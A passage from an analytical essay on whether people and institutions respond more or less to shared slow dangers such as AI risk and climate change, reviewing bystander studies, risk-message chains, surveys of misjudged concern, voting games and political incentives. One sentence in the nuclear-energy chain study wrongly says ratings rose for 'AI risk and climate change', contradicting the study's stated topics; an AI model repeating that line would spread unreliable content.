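AI risk and climate change differ from the smoke experiment in ways that mostly support Grace's argument. The students had only minutes, and the back-and-forth she describes needs time. They were also strangers busy with a form, while the public argues about climate change and AI constantly. When Gong and colleagues let groups talk before deciding, the groups bought more protection than individuals did. In Darley and Latané's seizure study, the presence of others made people *slower* to report, which matters less when a danger takes decades to develop. But delay is serious if the harm builds up in the meantime, as with greenhouse gases, or if the danger arrives suddenly, as Yudkowsky expects of AI.

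Group size matters even more. If only one person in 10,000 is willing to raise an alarm while everyone else looks calm, a room of three will almost certainly stay silent, but a city of a million will have about a hundred people speaking up. In a whole society, somebody will nearly always speak up, as Yudkowsky has done, but it remains uncertain whether the rest will follow.

The smoke study can't show what happens after someone speaks up, since Latané and Darley were waiting only for a single report. Grace finds a hint in film of Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which participants answered a question after actors had all given the same wrong answer. When one actor gave the right answer, the participant did too, and was then friendly towards that actor. If one ally often makes this much difference, the smoke study only models how people behave before anyone speaks up. But agreeing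 with someone about an answer requires no sacrifice, unlike giving up flights or a job at an AI company.

The best argument for applying the smoke study to slow dangers is that such dangers are easy to explain away. Any single heatwave could have happened without climate change, and a worrying result from an AI system may look like a bug that the next version will fix. The effect should be stronger for AI, because informed people disagree about whether the danger exists. A layperson who sees most AI researchers carrying on with their work is in much the same position as a student in the study watching two calm strangers. However, the researchers may be calm because they know something the layperson doesn't, whereas the strangers were actors pretending to be calm. Only surveys can show whether people outside the laboratory misjudge each other's concern.

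Diffusion of responsibility should also carry over to AI risk and climate change, since everyone on Earth shares those risks. In the seizure study, believing that one or four other people were listening slowed people's responses. But this doesn't imply that nobody would act. In the filmed conflicts, an average of one helper per crowd would have required about 6% of bystanders to step in, and nearly four times that share did.

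## Does contact with other people raise or lower concern?

Contact with other people can raise or lower concern. When people pass on information about a danger, it tends to become more alarming, at least if they were already inclined to worry. But in ordinary life people seldom find out how worried others are, and in many countries they underestimate it. The experiments on how people talk about dangers are small, and no participant had to pay or do anything about the danger. The surveys of people's guesses about each other cover most of the world, but the guesses are harder to interpret than they seem.

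### How societies turn a risk up or down

Much of the research on talk about risk starts from the framework in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), which was adapted from communications theory. In that theory, a transmitter strengthens some of the signals it relays, weakens others, and adds or drops a few. Kasperson and colleagues thought that scientists, government agencies, news media, campaign groups and circles of friends all do this with information about danger, and called them "amplification stations". The information they pass on changes how the public behaves. That behaviour has further effects, such as new regulations or a fall in house prices, which the stations then talk about too.

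Despite the name, amplification stations can also make a danger seem smaller. Kasperson and colleagues' main example of a danger coming to seem larger is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States. They thought the radiation it released was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident led to stricter regulation, reduced the operation of reactors worldwide and increased opposition to nuclear power. Their examples of dangers coming to seem smaller include smoking, driving without a seat belt, and radon, a radioactive gas that collects indoors. Experts had documented these hazards well, but the public took relatively little interest in them.

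The filtering can begin before the public hears anything. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was dealing with ethylene dibromide, a chemical that farmers used to fumigate soil and grain and that also escaped into the air from leaded petrol. The agency knew that petrol was a significant source of exposure, but it concentrated on food and groundwater because people were very worried about contamination there. Journalists and politicians therefore heard about contaminated food and water from the start, but not about petrol fumes.

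The framework allows for either outcome, so it can't settle whether Grace is right. Kasperson and colleagues called it "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever predict which risks grow and which fade. They also compared the public's reaction with experts' technical assessments, which is a different comparison from hers. An isolated person who read about Three Mile Island might have been just as frightened as everyone else.

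In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described one way concern can feed on itself, which they called an *availability cascade*. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily examples come to mind. Every public mention makes examples easier to recall, so more people believe in the danger and mention it too. Others join in because they don't want to seem ignorant or uncaring. This last step is the reverse of fear shame, since people exaggerate their alarm to protect their reputations. It fits Grace's observation that some political communities make people embarrassed *not* to voice concern about climate change.

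### What people drop and add when they pass on a warning

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) studied what happens to a warning as people pass it on in conversation. The subject was triclosan, a common antibacterial chemical whose safety was in dispute. In each of 15 chains, the first person spent 18 minutes reading six articles with differing views of triclosan, then discussed it with a second person for as long as they liked. The first person left, the second talked to a third, and so on for up to ten people. None of them could answer basic questions about triclosan beforehand, so almost everything that people further down a chain knew about it came from one other person.

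Facts disappeared quickly. In a chain that Moussaïd and colleagues describe as typical, 30 pieces of information came up in the first conversation. Thirteen reached the second conversation and only three reached the end, all in distorted form. People also added seven pieces along the way, two of which lasted. The chains also diverged, with one coming to focus on Greenpeace protests, another on breastfeeding and a third on environmental damage.

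Alarming statements lasted longer than reassuring ones in the chains that Moussaïd and colleagues studied. The curves they fitted to their data imply that, by the tenth position, a chain kept about 24% of its original number of alarming statements but only 11% of its reassuring ones. If a chain began with equal numbers of each, about 69% of the statements would therefore be alarming by that point. People who thought triclosan was dangerous tended to drop the reassuring parts of the message, but those who thought it fairly safe tended to drop the alarming parts.

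It is less clear that the participants themselves became more worried. Since they didn't know about triclosan beforehand, they first rated the danger of chemicals in food and cosmetics in general, and rated triclosan only after their conversations. If we put both ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, the line that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted is

change in rating = 0.45 × (percentage of alarming statements heard − earlier rating) − 14.

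Someone who had earlier given chemicals in general the average rating, 65, would have to hear a message that was 96% alarming before rating triclosan as more dangerous. The experiment is therefore good evidence that messages become more alarming, but much weaker evidence that people become more alarmed. It doesn't show that talking calmed people down either, because the two ratings were about different things.

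Moussaïd and colleagues then simulated longer chains. Each simulated person shifted their view partway towards the message they received, then altered the message to fit that view before passing it on. A group's initial leaning usually became more extreme, even if the original message supported the opposite view. After 50 retellings, the message was nearly always either strongly alarming or strongly reassuring.

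So the real chains probably became more alarming because their members leaned towards worry from the start. If conversation outside the laboratory works like this, talking about AI will push each group further towards the worry or calm it started with. Grace would then be right that concern can build up when people share it, but only in groups that are already somewhat concerned.

Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, ran a similar experiment with written messages and two better-known topics. They arranged 154 people, mostly in their early twenties, into 14 chains. Half the chains wrote about nuclear energy, which psychologists class as a *dread risk*, a risk people see as uncontrollable, fatal, involuntary and catastrophic. The other half wrote about food additives, which arouse much less dread. The first person in each chain read four articles, chosen to balance positive and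 negative statements. Each later person read only the previous person's message, with one exception described below.

Messages about nuclear energy became more negative as they passed from person to person, while messages about food additives showed no clear trend. Jagiello and Hills conclude that messages about a risk become more negative faster when people dread it. Their data don't really establish this, because the difference between the two trends was far from statistically significant, although a study with only seven chains of people per subject could easily have missed a real difference. It is safer to say that messages about nuclear energy were more negative overall, with 74% negative statements against 65% for food additives.

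People in this experiment became more worried. They rated the danger before and after receiving a message, and their ratings rose by an average of 13 points out of 100, about equally for AI risk and climate change. The rise was larger for people who received a more negative message and smaller for people who already knew a lot about the subject.

The experiment also provides a rough baseline for isolated individuals. The first person in each chain had read the articles but received no message from anyone else, while people further along learned about the subject through someone else's reaction to it. By the sixth position, messages about nuclear energy were clearly more negative than those the first readers had written. Contact therefore led people to express more alarm than the facts alone had produced in the first readers. Those readers were not strictly isolated, though, since they had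 probably heard people argue about nuclear power all their lives.

Jagiello and Hills also tried to undo the effect. They split each chain in two at the sixth position, giving one new participant only the previous message and the other the original articles as well. Those who also saw the articles distorted 20% of statements, compared with 61% for those who saw only the message. But their messages about nuclear energy were still much more negative than the first readers' had been. Once people have absorbed somebody else's alarm, a balanced set of facts doesn't seem to return them to an isolated reader's level of concern.

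AI catastrophe, as people who fear it describe it, fits the definition of a dread risk almost perfectly. Climate change is slower and more familiar, which makes it a bit more like radon or smoking. On this evidence, talk should raise concern about AI at least as easily as concern about the climate. The smoke-filled room experiment suggested the opposite, because people in company should find a disputed danger like AI easier to explain away. Both could be true, since people may keep each other calm until somebody mentions the danger and then alarm each other.

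### An evening of argument about AI

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report what an audience at Harvard University thought before and after a discussion on 11 March 2026 of the case that AI could kill everyone. Soares, MIRI's president, summarised the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and from people working on AI safety. The audience had another 13 minutes for questions.

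Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered both times, and their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same. Most ranges are about 20 points wide, so a mean rise of six points is roughly what we would see if a third of these respondents moved up one range and almost everyone else stayed put.

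Estimates changed most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. Their mean estimate rose by 12 points, and nobody in the group lowered theirs. Two of the ten people who called themselves experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

This is weak evidence. One of the two people reporting the results had just spent an hour trying to persuade the participants. There was no control group, and people who attend a talk with that title are not typical. Their mean estimate was already 50.5% when they arrived, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, though the researchers' question did not assume that nobody would restrain the companies. Attendees answered anonymously, but some may still have given the answer they thought was expected.

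The event also tested persuasion by a speaker more than contact among equals. The audience mostly listened, and someone watching the recording alone at home might have changed their views just as much.

Before the event, people who had heard a great deal about AI risk gave much the same estimates as people who had heard little. If years of exposure steadily increased worry, those who had heard more should have been more worried. That may still be true in the wider population, because newcomers who weren't worried had little reason to attend.

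### What people think other people think

Outside experiments, people judge each other's concern from what others say and do. If Yudkowsky is right that people hide their alarm, people should underestimate how concerned others are. To test this, researchers have to ask people about their *second-order beliefs*, their beliefs about what other people believe.

In 2021 and 2022, interviewers for the Gallup World Poll asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. Weighted by population, 69% said yes. The interviewers also asked how many out of 100 other people in the same country would be willing, and the average guess was 43. The average guess was below the share who said yes in every country, and 81% of people guessed too low. If the answers were sincere, this is a case of pluralistic ignorance, in which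 people misjudge what most others think.

Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Alone together* (2026) reports on a later survey, the World Risk Poll, for which Gallup interviewed more than 143,000 people in 140 countries during 2025. Respondents said whether climate change was a very serious threat, a somewhat serious threat or no threat to people in their country over the next 20 years, and then which answer they thought most other people in the country would give. The table shows the percentages who answered "very serious".

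| Where | See a very serious threat | Think most others do | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income countries | 49 | 20 | 29 |
| Upper-middle-income countries | 36 | 32 | 4 |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Low-income countries | 47 | 42 | 5 |
| Portugal | 66 | 24 | 42 |
| United States | 51 | 10 | 41 |
| India | 33 | 31 | 2 |
| China | 23 | 29 | −6 |

Gallup's *Wealthy Nations Don't See Their Own Climate Anxiety* concludes that people in most of the world generally know what others in their country think, and that rich countries are the exception. The averages for income groups suggest this, but in 110 of the 140 countries the gap between perceived and actual worry was at least five points, and people almost always underestimated how worried others were. The average gaps outside rich countries are probably small because China and India have so many people, and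 Indians judged others' worry almost correctly while the Chinese overestimated it.

Even so, the differences between countries are hard to explain by human nature alone. The urge not to look frightened is presumably as common in China as in the United States. If it were the main cause, Chinese people would also underestimate each other's concern, and they don't. People may instead judge each other's concern by public debate. A country whose politicians argue over whether climate change matters will seem less worried than one whose politicians don't, whatever its citizens privately think.

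The two surveys also differ on where the gap is widest. On the question about giving 1% of income, people underestimated each other *less* in richer countries. The results conflict less than they seem to, because seeing a threat is different from paying to prevent it. People in a poor country hit by floods may know that their neighbours are afraid but still doubt that they would give up income. In the richest fifth of countries, 62% said they would give, compared with 78% in the poorest fifth, so people in richer countries also had less room to underestimate others' willingness.

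### How much of the gap is real?

The World Risk Poll compares the share of people who hold a view with the share who think that *most* people hold it, and the two aren't quite comparable. In high-income countries as a whole, 49% saw a very serious threat, which is just short of a majority. If everyone there had known that figure, they could all have correctly declined to say that most people saw a very serious threat, and the poll would still have shown a 49-point gap.

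The American gap of 41 points has the same weakness, because 51% is barely a majority. The evidence from some other countries is much stronger. In Portugal, Spain, Germany, Uruguay, Argentina and Chile, more than 60% saw a very serious threat, so "very serious" was the right answer about most people's view. At most 36% in each country gave that answer, so these six publics misjudged what most of their fellow citizens thought.

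People in high-income countries misjudged how strongly others felt about climate change more than whether others were worried at all. When Lloyd's Register Foundation combined "very serious" with "somewhat serious" answers, 79% of people in these countries saw climate change as a threat and 76% thought that most others did. They thought their neighbours were mildly concerned, but about half of people said they were very concerned.

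A small gap doesn't prove that people know what others think, either, because it can also arise when people assume that others agree with them. If half a country saw a very serious threat, half saw none, and everyone thought that most others shared their view, the share who saw a very serious threat would equal the share who thought most others did. Yet at least half the country would be wrong about the others. The Foundation describes most adults in Asia as judging their compatriots accurately because they gave the same answer for themselves and for others, but people projecting their own opinions would do that too. Such projection could partly explain the small gaps in China and India.

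The question about income avoids the trouble with "most", since people guessed a number. But someone with no idea may say 50 out of 100, and if everyone had done so, the gap would still have been 19 points instead of 26. Blind guessing could therefore produce most of the gap, even if no one was especially pessimistic about other people. It can't explain the whole gap, because the average guess was below 50. People also weren't guessing completely blindly, since guesses were higher in countries where more people were willing.

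The 43% guess may also be closer to the truth than the 69% figure, because people pay much less for climate protection when the money is real. Respondents who guessed 43% may have been thinking about what their neighbours would do if they actually had to pay. The survey answers do carry some information, since Americans who said they would give 1% also gave 43% more to a climate charity when they had real money to divide. But that is far from enough to show that 69% of the world would pay.

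Even after these adjustments, people in at least some countries underestimate how much others worry about climate change, as Yudkowsky would expect. Embarrassment is only one possible cause. People may also seldom mention the climate because they are usually thinking about other things, not because they are hiding their concern. When the World Risk Poll asked people to name the greatest risks to their daily safety, they mentioned climate change and the environment less than road accidents, crime, health and the economy. Somebody who rarely hears neighbours bring up the climate may conclude that they don't care much, even if those neighbours would say they were very worried when asked.

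Yudkowsky's account implies that people underestimate each other's worry about AI by more than they do for climate change, because the danger from AI is more disputed and voicing fear of it risks more ridicule. The Harvard poll can't test this because attendees gave only their own estimates. A good test would ask people how worried they are about AI and then how many out of 100 others would say the same. Asking the same people about climate change, and comparing the gaps between actual and guessed worry, would cancel out much of the distortion from people who guess 50.

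### Would knowing the truth change what people do?

Pedro Conceição, who directs the United Nations office that helped to design the new World Risk Poll question, argues in *The surprising hurdle holding back climate action* that countries do too little in large part because people misjudge each other. He compares climate change to choosing which side of the road to drive on. Everyone wants to be on the same side, so they only need a signal about what the others will do. If most people already want climate action but don't know that most others do too, telling them should lead to a good deal more action.

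The comparison leaves out free riding. A driver who knows that everyone else keeps left has good reason to keep left too, but a person who knows that everyone else will cut emissions may feel less need to cut their own. Good information about other people could therefore make the climate problem worse, even though it solves the driver's problem.

Contact with other people can raise or lower concern, depending on what those people are like. Some are *conditional cooperators*, who contribute more when they believe others are contributing. For them, climate action is rather like driving on the same side of the road, because they want to do what others do. Others would do less if they thought someone else was dealing with the problem, as people did in Darley and Latané's seizure study. Lloyd's Register Foundation worries that people in China and India may see that others share their concern and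 leave it to them to push for action.

The survey about giving 1% of income suggests that conditional cooperation is the stronger tendency. When people's estimate of the share of their compatriots who would give was one percentage point higher, they were 0.46 points more likely to say they would give themselves. If beliefs about others caused all of this association, correcting the 26-point underestimate would raise the share willing to give by about 12 points (26 × 0.46), from 69% to 81%.

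This is probably too hopeful. People who would give 1% may assume others are like them, so some of the association must come from projection, and correcting people's beliefs wouldn't change that part. The 12-point gain is also in what people say they would do. If half of the association is projection, and half of those who newly say yes wouldn't pay, the gain shrinks to about three points.

Experiments can provide better evidence by telling some people the true figures and comparing them with others who aren't told. The Foundation cites a 2019 study by Mildenberger and Tingley as showing that people support climate policy more after updating their beliefs about others. It doesn't give the size of the effect, and accepts that researchers have done too little work on whether any change in behaviour lasts. Conceição likewise says that such corrections work but need to be kept up. This evidence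 is too limited to support the claim that misperception is one of the main obstacles to climate action.

A correction would also have to spread from person to person, because few people read survey reports. The experiments with chains suggest that its figures would probably be lost first, and that what the tenth person heard would depend heavily on whether the people in between were inclined to believe that others cared.

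The share of people in high-income countries who see climate change as a very serious threat fell from 54% in 2019 to 49% in 2025. In eight of those countries, including the United Kingdom, Canada and Spain, it fell by at least ten points between 2023 and 2025. People in these countries have discussed climate change for decades, so the escalation that Grace describes can evidently reverse. Perhaps people who think they are alone in worrying gradually worry less, but wars and living costs could equally have drawn people's attention away from the climate. The World Risk Poll first covered other people's views in 2025, so its next round should show whether concern falls fastest where people now feel most alone in it.

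## Why might institutions do more than their members would alone, or less?

Institutions can raise or lower a society's response to a danger even if nobody is afraid to look foolish. A government can do much more than its citizens would do separately, even if none of them becomes more worried, because it can make everyone pay. But it may do very little if most of the benefit goes to people outside its borders, or if voters punish it for the cost.

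### What a binding vote changes

Suppose 1,000 people share a danger, and any of them can take a precaution that costs $100 and is worth $1 to each of the 1,000. Someone deciding alone would pay $100 to gain $1. That is true however many others have already taken the precaution, because this person benefits from the others' precautions either way. So if people care only about their own costs and benefits, nobody takes it.

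Now suppose they vote on a rule that everyone must take the precaution. For each voter, the rule is worth

1,000 × 1 − 100 = 900,

so they all vote yes. They are as selfish as before and believe the same things about the danger. The voluntary-action baseline is zero and the policy-demand baseline is 100 a head. An isolated individual would also do nothing, so Grace's guess is true of this society although nobody in it has discussed the danger with anybody.

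Embarrassment would have to have a very strong effect to reverse this. If seeing the others look calm made each person think the danger was only half as serious, the rule would still be worth 500 to them and cost 100. It would fail only if they came to think the danger less than a tenth as serious as they would have alone. But few real measures return ten times their cost. If the rule returned 150 for every 100 spent, it would fail if perceived danger fell by just over a third.

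### Votes on behalf of people who cannot pay you back

The voters in this example gain from their own rule, but much of the benefit of cutting emissions goes to people who aren't born yet. A selfish voter has no reason to pay for that part of the benefit.

In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues tested this harder case. Five people shared a pool of 100 units. Each could take up to 20, and earned no money for leaving units behind. If the group took 50 or less in total, the pool refilled for another group of five; otherwise, every later group got nothing. After each group, there was an 80% chance that another would follow.

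Most people were generous anyway, with 68% taking no more than their fair share of 10 units, but the pools still collapsed. Only four of the 18 games that went on to a second group had a full pool to hand over, and no pool was left by the fourth group.

The experimenters then had other groups vote. Each member proposed an amount, and everybody received the median proposal. All 20 pools lasted until their games ended.

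Most of this improvement probably came from how the votes were combined. Suppose people who cooperate take 10 units and everyone else takes 20. If people choose for themselves, a single greedy member exhausts the pool, so all five must cooperate for it to survive. With 68% of people cooperating, that happens about 15% of the time (0.68⁵). Under the median rule, three cooperators out of five are enough, and about 81% of groups will have at least three. So the rule alone could have raised the survival rate from 15% to 81% without making anybody more generous.

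People also became more generous under voting. 88% proposed a fair share or less, which raises the expected survival rate to nearly 99%. Hauser and colleagues attribute the change to conditional cooperators, who make sacrifices when a binding vote assures them that others will do the same.

A later version of the game suggests that this reassurance can matter more than the direct effect of making the median vote binding. In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023), the limit was 40 units, so a fair share was only 8. Groups refilled the pool 16.7% of the time without a vote and 87.5% of the time with one. The researchers then simulated what would have happened if the median of the choices people made without a vote had been binding. The survival rate rose only from 19% to 33% in the simulations,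 while real voting groups reached 90%.

The 33% figure implies that only about 40% of people took a fair share when they chose for themselves. If people had voted the same way, the majority would usually have exhausted the pool. Voting worked because many of them asked for less once they knew that everyone would get the same. This matters for dangers that demand large sacrifices, because even if few people are cutting their own emissions, most might still vote for a rule making everyone do so.

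These results also help separate the effect of being together from the effect of a binding decision. Balmford and colleagues recruited 415 people through Amazon's online labour market, so their groups were strangers who never met in person, much as in the fifth condition of the experiment proposed earlier. It seems that a group can do much more than its members would separately, without any of the back-and-forth that Grace describes.

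The stakes were tiny, though. Each unit was worth five cents, so a player who took 8 units instead of 20 gave up 60 cents. Balmford and colleagues cite studies suggesting that the size of the stakes makes little difference, but one of those studies involved stakes of a dollar. People might vote differently on giving up a tenth of their income.

Voting might also make people more selfish, since each voter can blame the result on the others. *Voting and (im)moral behavior* reports experiments that tested this. In one design, groups of five held £7.50 meant for charity, and members could take some of it for themselves. Its first two studies found no evidence that people behaved worse when a vote decided the outcome.

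### When nobody can bind everyone

Now divide the 1,000 people into 20 countries of 50. If one government makes its citizens take the precaution, it costs each of them 100 and brings each of them only 50, so they vote no. Governments now free ride on each other, as individuals did before, even though all the citizens would vote for a rule that covered all 20 countries.

A treaty helps only partly. If three countries sign, each of their citizens pays 100 and gets 150, which is better than if nobody had acted. People in a fourth country get the same 150 without paying. If their country joined, they would each get 200 but pay 100, leaving them with 100, so they are better off staying out. Larger countries have more reason to act. A country of 200 people would take the precaution even if no other country did, since each citizen would get 200 for 100.

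Competing companies are in the same position as the countries, and may be in a worse one. If each of the 20 countries were a company with 50 owners, the calculation would be the same, except that a company that took a precaution its rivals skipped might also lose customers to them. AI developers face this problem if being careful slows them down.

Hauser and colleagues tested an agreement that bound only part of each group. Three members had to follow the median of their own votes, while the other two took as much as they liked from the shared pool. In simulations of a long series of groups, based on people's choices, 1.5% of pools survived 15 groups, compared with 84% when the vote bound everybody. The researchers compare the partial agreement to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that bound only some countries.

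The comparison understates how well partial agreements work. A pool with a 76% chance of surviving each group has about a 1.6% chance of surviving 15 in a row, so a partial vote must have worked roughly three quarters of the time in any one group. That is far better than when nobody was bound, when four of 18 pools survived. Partial agreements did badly because a single failure was permanent, and a long enough series nearly always included one. An agreement that works three years in four is worth having if each year's failure does limited damage.

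### Reaching a target together

The game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), by Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, has no government. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which reports a later rerun, each player in a group of six received €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, an average of €20 each, the players kept the rest of their money, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing whatever they had kept, depending on the condition.

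Most groups missed the target. Even when the chance of losing everything was 90%, only about half of them reached it.

A player who paid a fair share in a successful group kept €20. In a group where nobody paid, a player could expect €4 on average if the risk was 90% (a 10% chance of keeping €40), €20 if it was 50%, and €36 if it was 10%. So the failures were sensible at 10% risk, at least in money terms, but not at 90%.

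A person facing the 90% risk alone would almost certainly pay half their money to remove it. Nobody ran that version of the experiment, but it is hard to imagine half of people refusing. If so, people who share a danger in this case do less about it than the same people would if each faced a separate one, and this shortfall against the personal-safety baseline has nothing to do with embarrassment.

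Selfishness alone doesn't explain the failures either. In the earlier example with 1,000 people, paying was always a loss for the person who paid. In this game, someone whose five partners have put in €100 should add the last €20, because it protects the €20 they have left. But players must start paying before they know whether the others will, and money put into a fund that falls short is wasted.

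In a similar experiment, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players did better when they could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, even when they came from different cultures. Generous players kept investing after their group had fallen behind. True free riders took no notice. This goes further than the chains of messages about nuclear power and triclosan, because what people said to each other affected how much they paid.

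Groups can also use disapproval to make people more careful. Lohse and Waichman (2020), in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, had groups contribute towards something that only later groups would enjoy. Groups left to themselves were unlikely to contribute enough, but letting members punish each other partly solved the problem. The fear of what others might think, which supposedly kept people in their seats in the smoke-filled room, can also get people to contribute when their group already expects it.

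### When nobody knows where the limit is

Players in these games usually knew the target. But climate scientists don't know exactly how much warming would trigger an irreversible change such as an ice sheet's collapse, and nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be before people lost control of it.

Uncertainty of this kind can destroy cooperation even if it doesn't change anyone's estimate of the average danger. Take six people who will each lose 18 if their combined payments miss a target. Suppose they know only that the target lies somewhere within a range, with every point equally likely. Within that range, each extra unit paid reduces the chance of missing the target by 1 divided by the width of the range. To the person paying, an extra unit is therefore worth

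18 ÷ width of the range.

If the range is 10 wide, paying 1 is worth 1.80 to the person who pays, so even a selfish person pays. If the range is 60 wide, paying 1 is worth only 0.30 to that person. A selfish person stops paying once the range is wider than 18, but the group still gains from each payment until the range is wider than 108, because all six people benefit. With a range of 60, for example, each unit paid is worth 6 × 0.30 = 1.80 to the group.

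Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested in the laboratory a theory that predicts groups will avoid disaster when uncertainty about the threshold is below a certain level, and fail when it is above. Their results strongly supported this, with behaviour changing sharply around that level. A modest improvement in climate science could therefore make a great difference to cooperation or none, depending on whether it reduced uncertainty below that level.

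Binding votes make uncertainty less harmful, as the arithmetic suggests. Someone voting on whether all six members must pay another unit compares a cost of 1 with a benefit of 1.80, and votes yes. Balmford and colleagues told some groups only that the limit lay between 30 and 50 units. Groups that voted refilled the pool 84.6% of the time, almost as often as those that knew the limit was 40. The difference was larger in the simulations, at 78% for groups that didn't know the limit and 90% for those that did. Groups that didn't vote did badly whether or not they knew the limit.

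A range of 30 to 50 is mild uncertainty, because everyone in the game knew that the limit existed and what would happen if they passed it. With AI, people disagree about whether there is a limit at all, and none of the experiments here tested how groups vote when some members believe the danger is imaginary.

### People whose job is to worry

Institutions can also do more because they can pay someone to study a danger. If understanding it properly takes 200 hours, few people will do it in their own time, but a town of 1,000 people can hire someone to do it for the equivalent of 12 minutes' work each.

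This advantage matters less in Grace's comparison than it seems to, because an isolated individual, as defined earlier, already knows the facts. But specialists also keep watching after everyone else has lost interest, and they don't have to explain why they are worried, because that is their job.

Grace gives fire wardens as an example. People in the filmed test ignored an alarm but moved at once when someone in a vest told them to go. She suggests that an AI company could employ someone to review the safety of its projects, with the power to make colleagues stop working on one. It is important that the company grant this authority beforehand, while everyone is calm.

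Relying on wardens can keep people from acting on their own. Several people who stayed put assumed that somebody would come and lead them out if it mattered. If a society has specialists for most dangers, people may reasonably take the absence of a warning to mean that they are safe, even from a danger nobody has been hired to watch for.

Grace also argues that rules let people act cautiously without looking afraid. A dean who requires students to leave their dormitory whenever the alarm rings doesn't have to look nervous in front of them each time. The campus police who enforce the rule don't look frightened either, because they are following a protocol and would be in trouble with their superiors if they ignored it. Somebody had to choose caution freely, but they did it from an office, long before there was any smoke. Grace calls this making policy "from a distance".

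If this is right, fear shame could be as strong as Yudkowsky thinks throughout a country and still have little effect on its fire regulations. Students who would stay in a smoky room if left to themselves leave because of a rule written by someone who felt no pressure to stay. Laboratory groups have no such rules, which is another reason the 1968 experiment is a poor model of a government.

Rules made in this way aren't necessarily good. Grace admits that the authority behind a dormitory alarm has no special insight into whether burnt toast warrants calling the fire brigade, though she thinks erratic caution might be better than a constant lack of it. Rules also cover only the dangers that somebody thought of. And the people who write a rule can usually change it. A company may adopt a limit while it requires no sacrifice, then drop it when keeping it would mean losing to a competitor.

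### What voters reward

Everything so far assumes that a government does what its citizens vote for. In practice, citizens vote for politicians, who learn what wins votes.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared US government spending on natural disasters with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster, but not for spending on preparing for one. They estimated that $1 of preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage, and concluded that voters' habits lead the government to spend too little on it. Preparedness received 3% of federal disaster spending between 1985 and 2010, and relief received the rest, according to Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021).

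Further dollars may return less than $15 each, since the most useful flood defences presumably come first. But the return would have to fall very far before a 3% share was justified. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, by the 2035 Initiative, a climate policy research group, gives a range of $4 to $15, and even $4 for every $1 spent is an excellent return.

Researchers disagree about why governments neglect disaster preparedness. Michael Bechtel, a political scientist whose research Route Fifty describes, thinks people oppose preparedness spending because they know too little about its advantages. He finds that a lack of experience with disasters doesn't explain their opposition. The 2035 Initiative argues that voters don't oppose the spending, and that legislators neglect preparedness because they wrongly believe the public prefers relief.

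If the 2035 Initiative is right, voters privately want caution and politicians misjudge them. This would be pluralistic ignorance again, but among politicians, where Yudkowsky didn't look for it. It would be a serious problem for collective action, but easier to fix than selfishness or indifference.

Both findings could still be true. People may say they favour preparedness when the subject comes up but not reward it at an election, because they notice a relief cheque more than a flood that didn't happen. Healy and Malhotra's evidence is about how people voted, so it is the better guide to what a politician has reason to do.

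Even so, their study shows only that governments prepare too little for disasters, not that they prepare less than individuals would. Many people in Schade and colleagues' experiment wouldn't pay to insure themselves, so voters who ignore preparedness may be treating public dangers as they treat their own. A government that makes the same mistake is no worse than its citizens, and Grace's guess could still be right. Voters' short-sightedness supports Yudkowsky's side only if people are more careful about their own safety than they are when voting.

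### Short terms and well-organised opponents

Short terms of office, unlike short-sighted voters, can make a government do less than its citizens would. If a town has a 2% chance each year of a flood costing 100 million, a barrier that prevents the flood saves an average of 2 million a year. A barrier costing 10 million would therefore pay for itself in five years and save an average of 60 million in flood damage over 30 years.

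Over a mayor's four-year term, however, the barrier saves an average of only 8 million, less than it costs. There is also a 92% chance (0.98⁴) that no flood comes before the next election, in which case voters will have paid for a barrier and seen no benefit from it. The mayor therefore has good reason to leave it to someone else, even though the residents, who expect to stay for decades, have good reason to want it.

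This argument applies best when a single elected person must take the blame for the cost. But political parties outlast their leaders, civil servants often stay for a whole career, and many residents are also impatient. A permanent agency with its own budget would build the barrier.

Organised opponents can stop a measure that nearly everyone wants. In the earlier example, 1,000 people vote on a precaution worth 900 to each of them. Suppose ten of them own a factory that the precaution would close, at a further cost of 20,000 each. Those ten would each lose 19,100 overall and the other 990 would each gain 900, so society would still gain 700,000 in total.

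Each owner has about 21 times as much at stake as anybody else, and only ten owners need to organise. The other 990 people would have to pay for their own campaign, and each could benefit from it without contributing. The vote was supposed to solve the problem of free riding, but free riding also makes it harder to get the vote held. The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives the general argument for why small groups with a lot to lose often defeat large groups whose members each have a little to gain.

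Small groups can push for caution in the same way. A company that builds flood barriers gains a great deal from each one, so it will lobby for them. Lobbying can make a society do more or less about a danger, depending on who profits from the danger and who profits from the remedy. When a danger is new, many companies may profit from its source before anyone can make a living by preventing it.

### Dangers that happen once or never

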